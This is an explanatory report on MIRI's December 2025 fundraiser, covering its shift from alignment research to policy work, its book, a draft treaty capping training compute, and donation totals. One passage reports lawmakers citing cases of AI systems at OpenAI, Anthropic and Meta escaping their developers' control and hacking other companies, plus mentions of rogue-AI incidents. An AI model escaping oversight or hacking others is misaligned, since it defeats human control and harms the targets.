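# MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser: The Appeal, Its Results and the Reactions

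## Why did MIRI go six years without a fundraiser, and how did its work change?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works to prevent human extinction from artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task. In December 2025 it opened its first fundraiser since 2019 and asked for $6M. Donors in 2019 had paid for alignment research, the technical work of making AI systems reliably pursue their makers' intended goals. The 2025 appeal sought money mainly for public communications and policy work, in the hope of an international halt to superintelligence development.

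Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. Yudkowsky dropped that assumption once he looked into it, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. Chief executive Malo Bourgon described the later history in MIRI's January 2024 strategy update. From about 2006 to 2012, MIRI mostly built communities concerned with existential risk and better reasoning. From 2013 it worked on Agent Foundations, mathematical research into what it means for a system to reason and pursue goals. In 2017 it moved to engineering-heavy projects that looked for a basis for AI other than gradient descent, the gradual adjustment by which developers train neural networks. Nate Soares, then executive director, wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* that this effort had "largely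 failed" and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. He could not tell whether MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory was to blame.

### The 2019 campaign and the gifts that followed

MIRI's last fundraiser before 2025 came a year before that admission and focused on growth. MIRI reported 20 research staff, including one due to start in February, and planned to add about ten more by the end of 2021. It projected a budget of $6.8M for 2020, up from around $6M. Soares conceded that progress had been "slower than expected" but said he felt less confused about the problem each week. MIRI sought $1M and raised $601,120 that month from over 259 donors, according to its *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review*. A fifth of the total came in a single minute of Facebook's Giving Tuesday matching event.

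MIRI offered eight possible reasons for the shortfall and said it did not know how much each one contributed. The first was cryptocurrency, since some donors had told MIRI they were waiting for a better price for ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. The second was MIRI's policy of keeping research private by default. Several donors either disagreed with the policy or felt they could not compare MIRI with other places to give without more published work. MIRI also mentioned changes in US tax law, fewer matching offers, and supporters who had left high-paying jobs to work on AI risk themselves. Another possible reason was chance, since one to four large donors usually determine how a MIRI campaign turns out, and in 2019 nobody gave more than $100,000.

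Luck and the ether price look like good explanations given what happened over the next 18 months. In April 2020 MIRI (2020) announced its largest grant so far, $7,703,750 over two years from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker close to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to direct money to where it does the most good. With the second half of a 2019 grant, this came to $4.38M a year, about 60% of MIRI's expected budget. Most of the new money came from the foundation Good Ventures, whose grant page, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020), lists $6,243,750 for general support. Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, was to supply the other $1.46M, but Open Philanthropy later dropped its partnership with him and other funders covered his part.

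By December 2020, MIRI had received another $903,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which recommends grants paid largely by the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn, and about $1.1M from other contributors. MIRI held no fundraiser that winter because it had enough money and, after its main research programme failed, no settled plan to present to donors. It said it would make its case when its plans were "more solid".

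MIRI then received two gifts in cryptocurrency within a short time of each other, and announced them in May 2021. According to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021), an anonymous investor gave 3,001 MKR, tokens of a lending and currency project on Ethereum, which MIRI sold for $15,592,829. MIRI could spend at most $2.5M of this gift in each year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5,592,829 only from 2025. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum, gave 1,050 ether worth $4,378,159, or about $4,170 apiece. Both donors had given before, in 2017, when MIRI's campaign did well, but neither can have made a large gift in the 2019 campaign, given its $100,000 ceiling.

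The tax filings in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* fit this account. The two gifts made up more than three quarters of the $25.8M in contributions MIRI reported for 2021, and MIRI then used the money to cover its expenses.

| Year | Contributions | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $4.5M | $6.1M | $8.6M |
| 2020 | $7.6M | $7.7M | $9.6M |
| 2021 | $25.8M | $6.8M | $29.6M |
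| 2022 | $1.6M | $5.3M | $23.8M |
| 2023 | $1.2M | $6.9M | $19.7M |
| 2024 | $0.6M | $6.5M | $15.2M |

From 2022 to 2024, contributions covered about 18% of MIRI's spending. Contributions in 2024 were $595,907, the lowest in any filing since 2010. These low totals are weak evidence of what donors thought of MIRI, because it was barely asking for money. MIRI relied so little on contributions in these years that it changed its whole line of work without having to persuade anyone to pay for the change.

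### The argument for a halt

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, supporting research on a small scale and writing up its view of the situation. Yudkowsky wrote in late 2021 that he saw no "way out through hard work alone". MIRI developed its new strategy in 2023, and Bourgon explained the reasoning in the January 2024 update.

He began with alignment research. MIRI thought people understood far too little about how to align smarter-than-human systems, and that most of the field was either working on questions other than the main difficulty or assuming that difficulty away. MIRI also thought there was little time. When it polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median expectation was nine years until artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at all kinds of tasks. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, had impressed some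 of them more than they expected, and made it seem more likely that developers could build dangerous systems with few or no new ideas.

People had become more receptive to warnings about AI. MIRI used to think a worldwide moratorium would be so hard to win that even a technical solution looked more promising. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called for one anyway in *TIME*, and the article was the magazine's most visited web page for a week. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers in machine learning, spoke publicly about the danger. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Harlan Stewart of MIRI's communications team recounted in its newsletter that Bourgon was one of sixteen people at a US Senate forum on AI risk at the end of the year, and that the majority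 leader, Chuck Schumer, opened it by asking for everyone's "p(doom)", their probability of catastrophe.

Most of this measures attention. A week of web traffic is weak evidence of whether a government would sign a treaty, and the company heads asked for priority in their statement without mentioning a halt. Bourgon himself wrote that policy efforts of this kind were "very unlikely to save us" and that every other plan MIRI knew of looked worse. Because his argument compares poor options, it can hold even if treaties are quite unlikely to work, but any good news about alignment could weaken it.

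MIRI therefore ranked policy and communications above research. Its policy goal was an agreement among major governments to stop progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood far more about it. If governments lacked the political will for that, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later. Communications would support the policy goal. MIRI would continue alignment research, but with less hope for it.

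Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, dissented in a footnote to the update. She agreed that a push on communications and policy could help in the short term, but she thought MIRI had the greater advantage in research over a longer period. She wanted MIRI to hire more empirical researchers to work on things like safety standards that regulators could use. She thought technical arguments for government scientists, regulators and decision-makers in the AI companies were needed more than philosophical arguments for the public. She also expected more from influence on those companies, and from agreement among academics, than from substantial regulation in the next one to three years. By April 2024 MIRI was hiring for the Technical Governance Team, a new group whose work resembled part of what she described. The team began with Thiergart and Peter Barnett and studies how a halt could be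 agreed, monitored and enforced.

Some people outside MIRI welcomed the update. One reader on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, called the change "rational, timely, humble". Others there asked how confident MIRI was that a research organisation could influence policy, and one predicted that it would gain little political influence while putting people off technical work. A commenter on the sister forum LessWrong disputed the update's premise, arguing that past failures were poor evidence that alignment would stay unsolved. By this person's count, only ten or twenty people had ever tried original approaches to the problem, and many of them shared the same starting assumptions. The commenter compared them to the physicists who spent decades looking for the ether before special relativity made the search pointless.

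Yudkowsky had said that present-day institutions cannot tell real alignment work from bogus work. Wei Dai, who had been arguing with MIRI about strategy since at least 2011, asked how policymakers could then know that MIRI was right about the difficulty of alignment. He also worried that if alignment seemed to make progress in the next few years, whether or not the progress was real, MIRI and people near it might lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to their other reasons for slowing down. He proposed that MIRI also talk about some of those reasons, such as that people are not wise enough to be trusted with godlike power even if the AI obeys them.

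The reply from MIRI's side was "we just call 'em like we see 'em", and that MIRI ought to lose credibility if its predictions turned out badly. It would argue openly against illusory progress and treat real progress as a reason to be less sure about a shutdown. Officials did not need to judge exactly how hard alignment is for the case to hold, since they could fairly easily establish that the problem was unsolved and that experts had no agreed way to solve it. MIRI also saw a danger in Dai's alternative, because a government that worries mainly about bad people controlling superintelligence may conclude that it should build it first.

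This answer is honest, but it addresses only MIRI's own reputation. Dai also feared that an overconfident campaign would taint everyone else who calls for a pause, and MIRI's willingness to be penalised does not protect them.

### Bluntness as a strategy

Gretta Duleba, who had joined as communications manager a year earlier, published MIRI's communications strategy on 29 May 2024. The goal was to convince major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide. MIRI thought the many compromises involved in passing ordinary legislation would leave any strong proposal too weak. It believed policymakers would go far enough only if they understood that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children.

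Policymakers and their staff were therefore the main audience. Duleba also wanted to reach the people who advise them, and was most hopeful about those with a national security background. She did not expect to win over most credentialed AI experts and did not think MIRI needed to. The general public mattered because elected politicians listen to voters. Technical readers remained an audience partly because they could catch MIRI's mistakes.

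Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic, stay within the range of respectable opinion and save up credibility, but she declined. Plenty of organisations were already building coalitions, she wrote, and many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but said something milder in public. She thought audiences had grown numb to that kind of politics, and that a request as large as a worldwide shutdown would never succeed if it were watered down. She accepted that MIRI might lose some invitations in the short run. She offered no measurements to support her position, and said that the effect of op-eds, podcasts and interviews was hard to measure and that MIRI was probably making some mistakes.

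The strategy also listed work that MIRI would not do. It would not organise protests or grassroots campaigns, though some staff joined protests as individuals. It would not build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, because MIRI thought that by the time anyone could demonstrate the most worrying ones, it would be too late. It would not try to make Yudkowsky more famous, because his time and energy were already a bottleneck and MIRI hoped to find another spokesperson. MIRI would first invest in durable material: a new website, a short book for general readers, which became *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and an online reference to accompany the book.

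### The campaign that MIRI put off

Duleba's post ended with a promise to raise funds later that year, but MIRI didn't. Instead, on 2 December 2024, MIRI (2024) published a status update by Alex Vermeer, the chief operating officer. He expected MIRI to finish the year with $16M in reserves, enough for just over two years. Hiring for the new teams was supposed to bring reserves below two years by then, but MIRI spent less than planned, and the stock and bond markets, where it held most of its reserves, had a good year. MIRI aimed to hold at least two years of reserves. Its 2019 fundraiser had aimed for 1.25 to 1.5 years.

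The cushion was somewhat thinner than Vermeer thought. He projected spending of $5.6M for 2024, and the tax filing for that year shows $6.5M.

Vermeer said openly that MIRI did not know how many of the funders who had backed its alignment research in 2019 would also back communications and policy. The new case might be easier to make, because it was simpler and the public had by now heard of the danger. It might also be harder, in which case MIRI would have to cut its plans drastically. He asked for donations and expressions of interest partly to get an early sense of which it would be.

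A reader on the EA Forum found it odd that MIRI's end-of-year post contained so little about its work that year, and asked why anyone should choose MIRI over other groups working on AI risk. A member of MIRI's communications team agreed that the post was light on details, and explained that much of the year had gone into "revving up", with new hires, a larger office and long projects not yet ready to announce. The team member added that it was reasonable for donors to wait until MIRI made a proper call for funds in 2025.

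## What did the December 2025 appeal ask for, and on what grounds?

Vermeer published the delayed appeal at the start of December 2025. He started from the central claim of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a superintelligence built with anything like today's techniques and understanding would kill everyone on Earth. MIRI argued that the leading AI companies were rushing to build one and that stopping them would take international coordination. It had one team to alert people to the danger and another to help policymakers respond. Vermeer left the argument for the central claim to the book and used the appeal to discuss MIRI's money, achievements and plans, which matter most to a donor who already accepts the danger and wonders whether MIRI can do anything about it.

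### The arithmetic

MIRI expected to spend about $7.1M in 2025 and to finish the year with $10M in reserves if it raised nothing more. Its median projection for 2026 spending was $8M. It wanted two years of reserves, or $16M at that rate, so it was $6M short. SFF had offered to match donations made by 31 December, up to $1.6M. With the full match, donors would need to give $4.4M.

MIRI also set a stretch target of $10M, made up of $8.4M from donors and the same $1.6M match. Vermeer wrote that this would let MIRI hire and start projects much faster and still hold two years of reserves. The reserves claim adds up, since another $10M would bring reserves to $20M, enough for two years at $10M a year, which was near the upper end of MIRI's projections.

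Even the median budget was larger than MIRI's spending in 2020, the highest of the previous six years. MIRI estimated that new staff accounted for $0.6M to $1M of the budget.

| Function | Staff | Other costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | $1.3M | $1.2M | $2.6M |
| Outreach | $2.0M | $1.2M | $3.2M |
| Research | $2.1M | $0.2M | $2.3M |

The figures are rounded, so they do not add up exactly. Anyone who gave in 2019 could easily misread the last line, because "research" in this budget mostly means the Technical Governance Team. MIRI said it still supported only a small amount of in-house alignment research.

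MIRI could have paid for its whole median 2026 budget out of savings and had $2M left, so it was in no danger of closing. Vermeer wanted two years of reserves so that MIRI could hire people and start long projects with some confidence, without having to put fundraising ahead of other work. That is a fair reason, since MIRI's contributions in 2024 came to less than a tenth of its expenses and it did not know how many of its old funders would pay for the new strategy.

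The $6M target depended heavily on MIRI's choice to seek two years of funding. MIRI (2025) told newsletter readers the next day that it had enough money for 15 months and wanted enough for 24. Its goal in the 2019 fundraiser had been 15 to 18 months, which would have left a gap of between nothing and $2M in 2025. Most of the target was therefore for security and room to grow, and donors could find out only part of what would not happen in 2026 without the money. The clearest information was about hiring. MIRI did not know whether it would add one or two people to its communications team or many more, and it cited funding as part of the reason.

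The bestselling book could not fill the gap either. Yudkowsky and Soares had warned before publication that they would probably never earn anything from it unless it did far better than they expected. MIRI had always meant the book as a warning and funded it for that purpose, and it reported that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than it brought in.

### What MIRI counted as success

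The book was the main achievement described in the appeal. It came out in September 2025 and reached number 7 on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. According to *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*, a LessWrong post that uses the book's initials, this was the combined print and e-book list, and the book was number 8 among hardcovers. MIRI also mentioned best-of-the-year lists from Audible and *The New Yorker*, and interviews on programmes such as *The Ezra Klein Show* and Sam Harris's *Making Sense*, which together had drawn millions of views. It described journalists' reactions as often polarised, with some calling the book a must-read and others dismissing it. A commenter on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, the EA Forum copy of the appeal, quoted at length from Clara Collier's critical review in *Asterisk* magazine.

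The endorsements came from an unusual mix of people, including Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and the economist Ben Bernanke. The names more useful to MIRI appear in its earlier newsletter item on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They include Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, Suzanne Spaulding, who once ran the US government's main cybersecurity agency, and Jon Wolfsthal, who advised the Obama administration on nuclear security. Duleba's 2024 strategy had identified advisers with that kind of background as its best hope, and MIRI had evidently reached some of them. But they were reading advance copies sent by MIRI, so their praise is better evidence of MIRI's contacts than of the book's effect on readers who picked it up in a shop.

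The sales rank calls for similar caution. MIRI (2026) told supporters that without their help the book might never have made the list, so the rank partly reflects the effort of people who already agreed with it. A reader of the LessWrong post wondered what the rank meant, given how few reviews the book had on Amazon. Another replied that bookshops use the list to decide what to stock, so a high rank would be useful even if friends of the authors had pushed it up. MIRI did not tell donors how many copies had sold. That figure, like the millions of views, would have shown how many people encountered the argument but not how many it persuaded.

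The Technical Governance Team's output is easier to inspect because most of it is written. In 2025 the team announced a research agenda built around the "off switch" from MIRI's 2024 strategy. It also helped write a draft treaty, posted on the book's website at publication, and turned it into a much fuller draft agreement in November. MIRI also listed comments to government bodies and work with the groups that advised on the code of practice for the EU's AI Act. Bourgon had testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons four days before the appeal. Aaron Scher, a researcher on the team, had been invited to speak on an expert panel before the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board about how to verify compliance with limits on AI. These invitations suggest officials take the team seriously enough to hear it. MIRI added that some readers in government and at think tanks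 considered the team's work top of its class, but did not name them.

### The draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would limit how much computation anyone may use to train an AI model, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and anything smaller would need neither. The upper limit is low by present standards, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much. People could keep using existing models.

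Governments would have to locate existing AI chips, track new ones and inspect the places where they run. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside those places. The H100 is an advanced Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The agreement would also prohibit research that leads toward superintelligence, including work on better training algorithms. Without that ban, the limits on computation would soon stop working. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and its makers would no longer need approval. Countries that refused to cooperate would face sanctions, and if those failed, coalition members could disrupt their projects. The halt might last for decades.

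Scher and colleagues concede that their plan gives up benefits from better AI, surrenders the American lead and creates some openings for authoritarian abuse, although they think the present course creates more. They also concede that the political will to adopt it does not exist. They believe the plan would work if governments adopted it immediately, but that new ways of building AI could undermine it later. This explains why MIRI's request is urgent and why its two teams depend on each other. The communications team must build political will for the restrictions while they can still be enforced.

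### Did the book change anyone's mind?

MIRI thought it was too early to assess the book's impact with confidence, but saw promising signs. Coverage of the AI industry now routinely mentioned rogue superintelligence, and conversations with policymakers felt more productive than a year earlier. Various members of Congress had told MIRI that the book had a valuable effect on their thinking, though the appeal doesn't name them, and politicians have reason to be polite about a book when they meet its author. MIRI also had nobody whose job was to measure which arguments worked, and this was one of the posts it hoped to fill.

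One member of Congress, the California Democrat Brad Sherman, has since gone on record. He held up the book at a hearing in January 2026. His bill's web page, Office of Rep. Brad Sherman's *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, quotes the book's title as a summary of the danger and names Soares as someone he consulted. This is good evidence that MIRI affected the draft bill, but poor evidence that it changed Sherman's mind, because he had compared engineered intelligence with nuclear weapons in a speech as early as 2007. The bill also falls far short of a halt. It would fund research into ways to detect and prevent goals and self-awareness in AI systems, and Sherman's office considers any future pause unlikely.

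Senator Bernie Sanders came much closer to what MIRI wants. Yudkowsky, Soares and other researchers briefed him in early 2026, and in April he held a public forum on the existential threat from AI. On 3 September he and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, pause advanced AI development until a regulator has rules in place, and commit the United States to seeking international agreements. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. On 23 September Sanders unveiled the legislation, which would also create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026).

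MIRI probably had some influence on the bill, since the briefing came first and the bill contains much of MIRI's programme, but how much is unclear. The announcement from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, mentions neither MIRI nor the book. Sanders and Casar instead pointed to recent cases in which AI systems at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had escaped their developers' control and hacked other companies, and to the companies' promises to stop, which they had not backed up.

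Concern in Congress had also begun to rise before the book went on sale. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* described a June 2025 hearing at which Representative Jill Tokuda called superintelligence "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now". Newsday reported that in April 2026 House members said they were worried about disclosures from companies such as Anthropic, which had restricted access to its Mythos model because it could hack major institutions. The greatest alarm came in September. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) traced it to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic after four months and written that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several current employees supported him, and dozens of members of Congress called for action. Even MIRI, when it announced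 in autumn 2026 that the global conversation on AI "has begun", credited Coxon's resignation, calls from inside the industry for a slowdown and a run of incidents with rogue AI.

Coxon's success suggests that the blunt message MIRI has bet on may work best when someone else delivers it. His plain statement that AI might kill everyone moved politicians, as Duleba had predicted. But he had given up his equity in Anthropic to say it, and colleagues who still worked there agreed with him in public. MIRI had been saying much the same for years from outside the industry. One senior Democrat told Solender that people who arrive with extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

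There is little evidence about the wider public. A March podcast episode, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), opened with the premise that people had moved on from the subject and that Soares was an exception. Like MIRI's opposite view that people were much more aware of the danger, this is one organization's impression.

The closest thing to a direct test took place at Harvard in March 2026. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) gave attendees the same questionnaire before and after a talk, a two-sided conversation and questions about the book, and matched the answers of 89 people. MIRI later cited the survey as a sign that the talk had made an impression. The survey measured only the immediate effect on people who chose to attend, so it doesn't show whether the change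 lasts or whether reading the book alone has the same effect. Another limitation is that Soares co-wrote the book.

### The plans for 2026

At the time of the appeal, MIRI's communications team had about seven full-time members, including Yudkowsky and Soares. MIRI expected the team to write less new material in 2026 and make more use of what it already had, mainly by supporting people who were already raising the alarm to their own audiences. It also wanted the team to respond faster to the news. Besides the person who would measure what worked, MIRI hoped to hire one person to follow AI developments and the public conversation about them, and another to manage relations with journalists, allied organisations and AI companies' safety teams.

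In a separate job notice, MIRI said it hoped to hire two to eight people within three months, most at salaries of $80,000 to $160,000. Eight people at those rates would cost $0.64M to $1.28M for a full year, about as much as the median budget allowed for new staff across the whole organisation. Hiring that many was therefore hard to justify without a good fundraiser.

The notice shows more clearly than the appeal what MIRI meant by experiments. It sketches a future team meeting in which one person is working with a well-known YouTuber, a screenwriter is preparing a pitch to Netflix, and a newcomer wants a few thousand dollars to make a series of TikToks. Another has tried out half a dozen metaphors with Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, to find the one people understand best. MIRI now wanted to put its ideas before "as many eyes as possible", while giving some audiences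 priority. This was a noticeably broader aim than in 2024, when Duleba had treated the public mainly as a way to reach elected politicians.

It also gave donors little evidence to judge by. In the discussion under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, someone from MIRI acknowledged that its record was little guide to projects unlike anything it had tried before, and offered the book as the nearest comparison. The comparison is partly reasonable, because MIRI had never run a campaign like the book's and still got the book into bookshops, onto television and in front of members of Congress. But a year of small experiments, unlike a book launch, has no set date or product. The analyst's job was probably the most important on the list, since without it MIRI would have trouble telling which experiments to stop. The hiring did go ahead, and by March 2026 the communications team had grown from 5 people to 13.

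The governance team had so far worked mostly on broad questions, such as whether anyone could monitor the computation that matters for frontier AI. MIRI wanted it to produce proposals that a sympathetic politician could use immediately. The team would work out what governments could do at different levels of political will, which laws should come first if legislators wanted to monitor chips, and what it would take to require tamper-proof checks on how chips are used. MIRI was looking for researchers, people with policy experience and writers who could make technical material readable. It also wanted more spokespeople, because Bourgon, Soares and the team's own researchers were doing most of the talking to officials. Later in December, *Announcing* (yams, peterbarnett and colleagues, 2025) invited applications for an eight-week research fellowship with the team, partly to find full-time staff.

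## How much money came in, when, and from whom?

Donors gave MIRI $1,802,437 in the December campaign, 41% of the $4.4M it had sought from them. That secured the full match from SFF and brought the total to about $3.4M, or 57% of the $6M target. Two more donors gave a combined $12.9M in early 2026, so MIRI raised far more than it had asked for.

### The final count

In January, MIRI counted just over $1.6M in direct donations. By the time it published *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), the figure had risen by almost $200,000, because some December gifts took weeks or months to arrive. These late gifts included cheques posted before the deadline, contributions from donors' employers, and grants from donor-advised funds, which are accounts where people set money aside for charity before deciding who gets it.

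The recap gives two totals, $3,402,437 and $3,409,437, without explaining why they differ. The difference almost certainly comes from rounding the match. SFF recommended $1,607,000 for MIRI in its 2025 grant round, and adding that to the direct donations gives exactly the higher total.

Only $1,392,000 of the SFF money appears in SFF's list of matching pledges. The other $215,000 was a "speculation grant", which SFF awards before a round ends to applicants who need money quickly. MIRI had told donors that the whole $1.6M depended on their gifts. That may be right, since SFF attached matching conditions to $0.88M of the round's speculation grants. But SFF did not say which grants had them. If MIRI's speculation grant had no such condition, donors had somewhat less to unlock than they thought.

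Most of the money came in the last week of December. MIRI received $514,853 before 25 December and $1,287,584 from then on, including $582,427 on 31 December alone. According to the final figures, direct donations stood at about $1.22M at the start of that last day, and if giving had stopped there, $380,000 of the match would have gone unclaimed. Supporters who had watched the slow start had reason to worry. The match probably explains some of the rush, but 31 December is also the last day for Americans to make gifts that count towards that year's taxes.

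About 350 people and organisations gave, though the true number is higher because MIRI counts all anonymous donors as one. The 155 who had given to MIRI before supplied 62% of the direct donations, averaging about $7,200 each. The 195 new donors supplied the other 38%, averaging about $3,500 each. MIRI described the group as "small donors", which is fair compared with a foundation, although about 50 of them gave roughly $5,000 or more.

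Vermeer had asked how many past funders would support the new strategy, and the 155 who returned are a partial answer. More than 259 donors had contributed in 2019 alone, so at least 100 of them either gave nothing in 2025 or gave anonymously. Some may have lost touch with MIRI over those six years or had less money to give.

### What the match was worth

SFF introduced matching pledges in 2025. Applicants choose a deadline and how much they want SFF's funder to add for each dollar they raise elsewhere, from $0.25 to $4. MIRI chose a one-to-one match and the earliest deadline. SFF explains in *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* that it wants to bring in a wider range of funders and let other donors help decide how much a group should receive. It also matches partial amounts, so MIRI did not have to raise the full $1.6M to receive matching funds.

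Whether a gift was matched depended on how much other donors gave. If others gave $1.2M, an extra $1,000 would have brought another $1,000 from Tallinn, and MIRI would have gained $2,000. If others gave $1.8M, they would already have used up the match, and the same gift would have added only $1,000.

A donor on 30 December could reasonably have believed the first case, but in hindsight the second was closer to the truth. On the final count, MIRI could have lost any single gift of up to about $200,000 and still collected the full match, though on January's count it had barely raised enough. The amount SFF matched may also differ from the amount MIRI reported, because SFF's rules exclude money that arrived after the deadline but include gifts that arrived after SFF announced the pledge and before MIRI opened its campaign.

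A part-time SFF employee discussed whether Tallinn's money would have gone to MIRI anyway in *Alexander Mueller's Shortform* (2025), a LessWrong discussion. The employee said that any money MIRI failed to claim would go back to Tallinn, but guessed that if MIRI had never asked for a match, SFF would have given it "less, but not a lot less".

These two statements are compatible, and they mean that the match was worth more to an individual donor than to MIRI. Once SFF had made the pledge, MIRI would lose any matching money that donors didn't claim, so donations that claimed it brought in extra funds. But if SFF would otherwise have given, say, $1.4M with no conditions, then by asking for a match MIRI risked that $1.4M for the chance of another $200,000. SFF encourages applicants to take that risk by giving extra weight, when it allocates grants, to those who request matching, because outside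 donations make Tallinn's money go further. The employee also expected a poor response from donors to make SFF less enthusiastic about MIRI in future.

Bourgon and Soares were two of the six evaluators on this round's Main Track, which recommended only $46,000 for MIRI. The other $1,561,000 came from the Freedom Track, a separate group made up of Nell Watson, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and one anonymous evaluator. SFF designed its process to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over projects that everyone mildly likes. MIRI's grant, the third largest in the published list, may therefore reflect the enthusiasm of only one or two people.

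### Was this MIRI's best campaign?

MIRI called the result the strongest in its history. That is true of the total and false of what donors gave.

| Campaign | Total | Known matching funds | Total without them | Donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2.50M | $0.30M | $2.20M | 358 |
| 2018 | $0.95M | about $0.35M | about $0.60M | 348 |
| 2019 | $0.60M | at least $0.05M | at most $0.56M | over 259 |
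| 2025 | $3.40M | $1.60M | $1.80M | about 350 |

The 2017 total also includes some matching. MIRI (2017) stated on its campaign page that the total included projected funds from a matching challenge, and that supporters had reached the challenge's $300,000 cap. Excluding matching, donors gave about $2.2M in 2017, some $400,000 more than in 2025. The 2025 campaign raised more with matching included, but most of that lead disappears after adjusting for the roughly 30% rise in US consumer prices between the two campaigns.

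The 2025 fundraiser compares better with the 2018 and 2019 campaigns. In *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review*, MIRI estimated that matching made up about 37% of that year's total, so direct donations in 2025 were roughly three times those of 2018. They were more than three times those of 2019, when MIRI's total included $45,915 from Facebook. The figures are not perfectly comparable, because MIRI counted employers' contributions as matching in 2018 and as direct donations in 2025.

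Cryptocurrency explains much of what was unusual about MIRI's 2017 fundraiser. MIRI reported that Buterin gave ether worth $763,970 near the end of the campaign. MIRI's *January 2018 Newsletter* (2018) also lists two bitcoin investors and several professional poker players among the largest donors. MIRI's *2017 in Review* (2018) credited the crypto community and Open Philanthropy with making 2017 its best fundraising year so far. A year later, after crypto prices had fallen, holders of cryptocurrency gave only about 6% of the campaign's money. Crypto markets were also down for much of the last quarter of 2025, and MIRI thinks this may have reduced what it received.

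Excluding Buterin's gift, donors gave about $1.44M in 2017, less than in 2025. The comparison is slightly unfair because the 2025 total still includes that year's largest gift, which can't be subtracted because MIRI hasn't published its size. Still, it suggests that MIRI's other supporters gave at least as much as before, in cash terms.

MIRI had about 350 donors in each of 2017, 2018 and 2025, even though by 2025 it had a bestselling book and millions of people had seen its interviews. More than half of the 2025 donors were new, so MIRI had replaced supporters it lost without increasing the total.

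Another Berkeley nonprofit, Lightcone Infrastructure, was raising money at the same time from many of the same readers. Lightcone runs LessWrong and a conference campus, and it had helped MIRI launch the book. It needed about $2M for 2026, hoped for $3M, and warned that it would probably close if it raised less than $1.4M. SFF was matching its donations too, but at only 12.5 cents per dollar. By June 2026 its page on the donation site Every.org showed $1,457,155 raised, excluding gifts made by other routes.

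Lightcone therefore raised at least four fifths as much in direct donations as MIRI did, with a match worth an eighth as much per dollar. Donors in this community will evidently give that much without a generous match, at least when the organisation would otherwise shut down. MIRI could not argue that it would shut down without donations, because it already had more than a year's budget in the bank.

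### The gifts of early 2026

MIRI expected to spend much of 2026 trying to raise the rest of the money. Then in January an anonymous donor offered $2.9M to complete the campaign's goal, which MIRI estimated at the time was about $2.8M away. Shortly afterwards Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10M. His gift was larger than Open Philanthropy's two-year grant of 2020 but smaller than the cryptocurrency gift MIRI received in 2021.

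| Source | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz | $10.0M | 61% |
| Anonymous donor | $2.9M | 18% |
| Direct donations in December | $1.8M | 11% |
| SFF | $1.6M | 10% |
| Total | $16.3M | 100% |

The total was $6.3M above the stretch target. MIRI had expected to start 2026 with $10M in reserves, so the new money would have raised them to about $26.3M. That would pay for 3.3 years at the median budget of $8M, or 2.6 years at $10M a year, near the top of MIRI's projections. MIRI wrote that its reserves had "roughly tripled", but by these figures they would have grown slightly less, to about 2.6 times the expected $10M.

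Three sources provided 89% of the money, and the roughly 350 donors who answered the public appeal provided the rest. The kind of large donor MIRI lacked in 2019 appeared this time, but only after the deadline.

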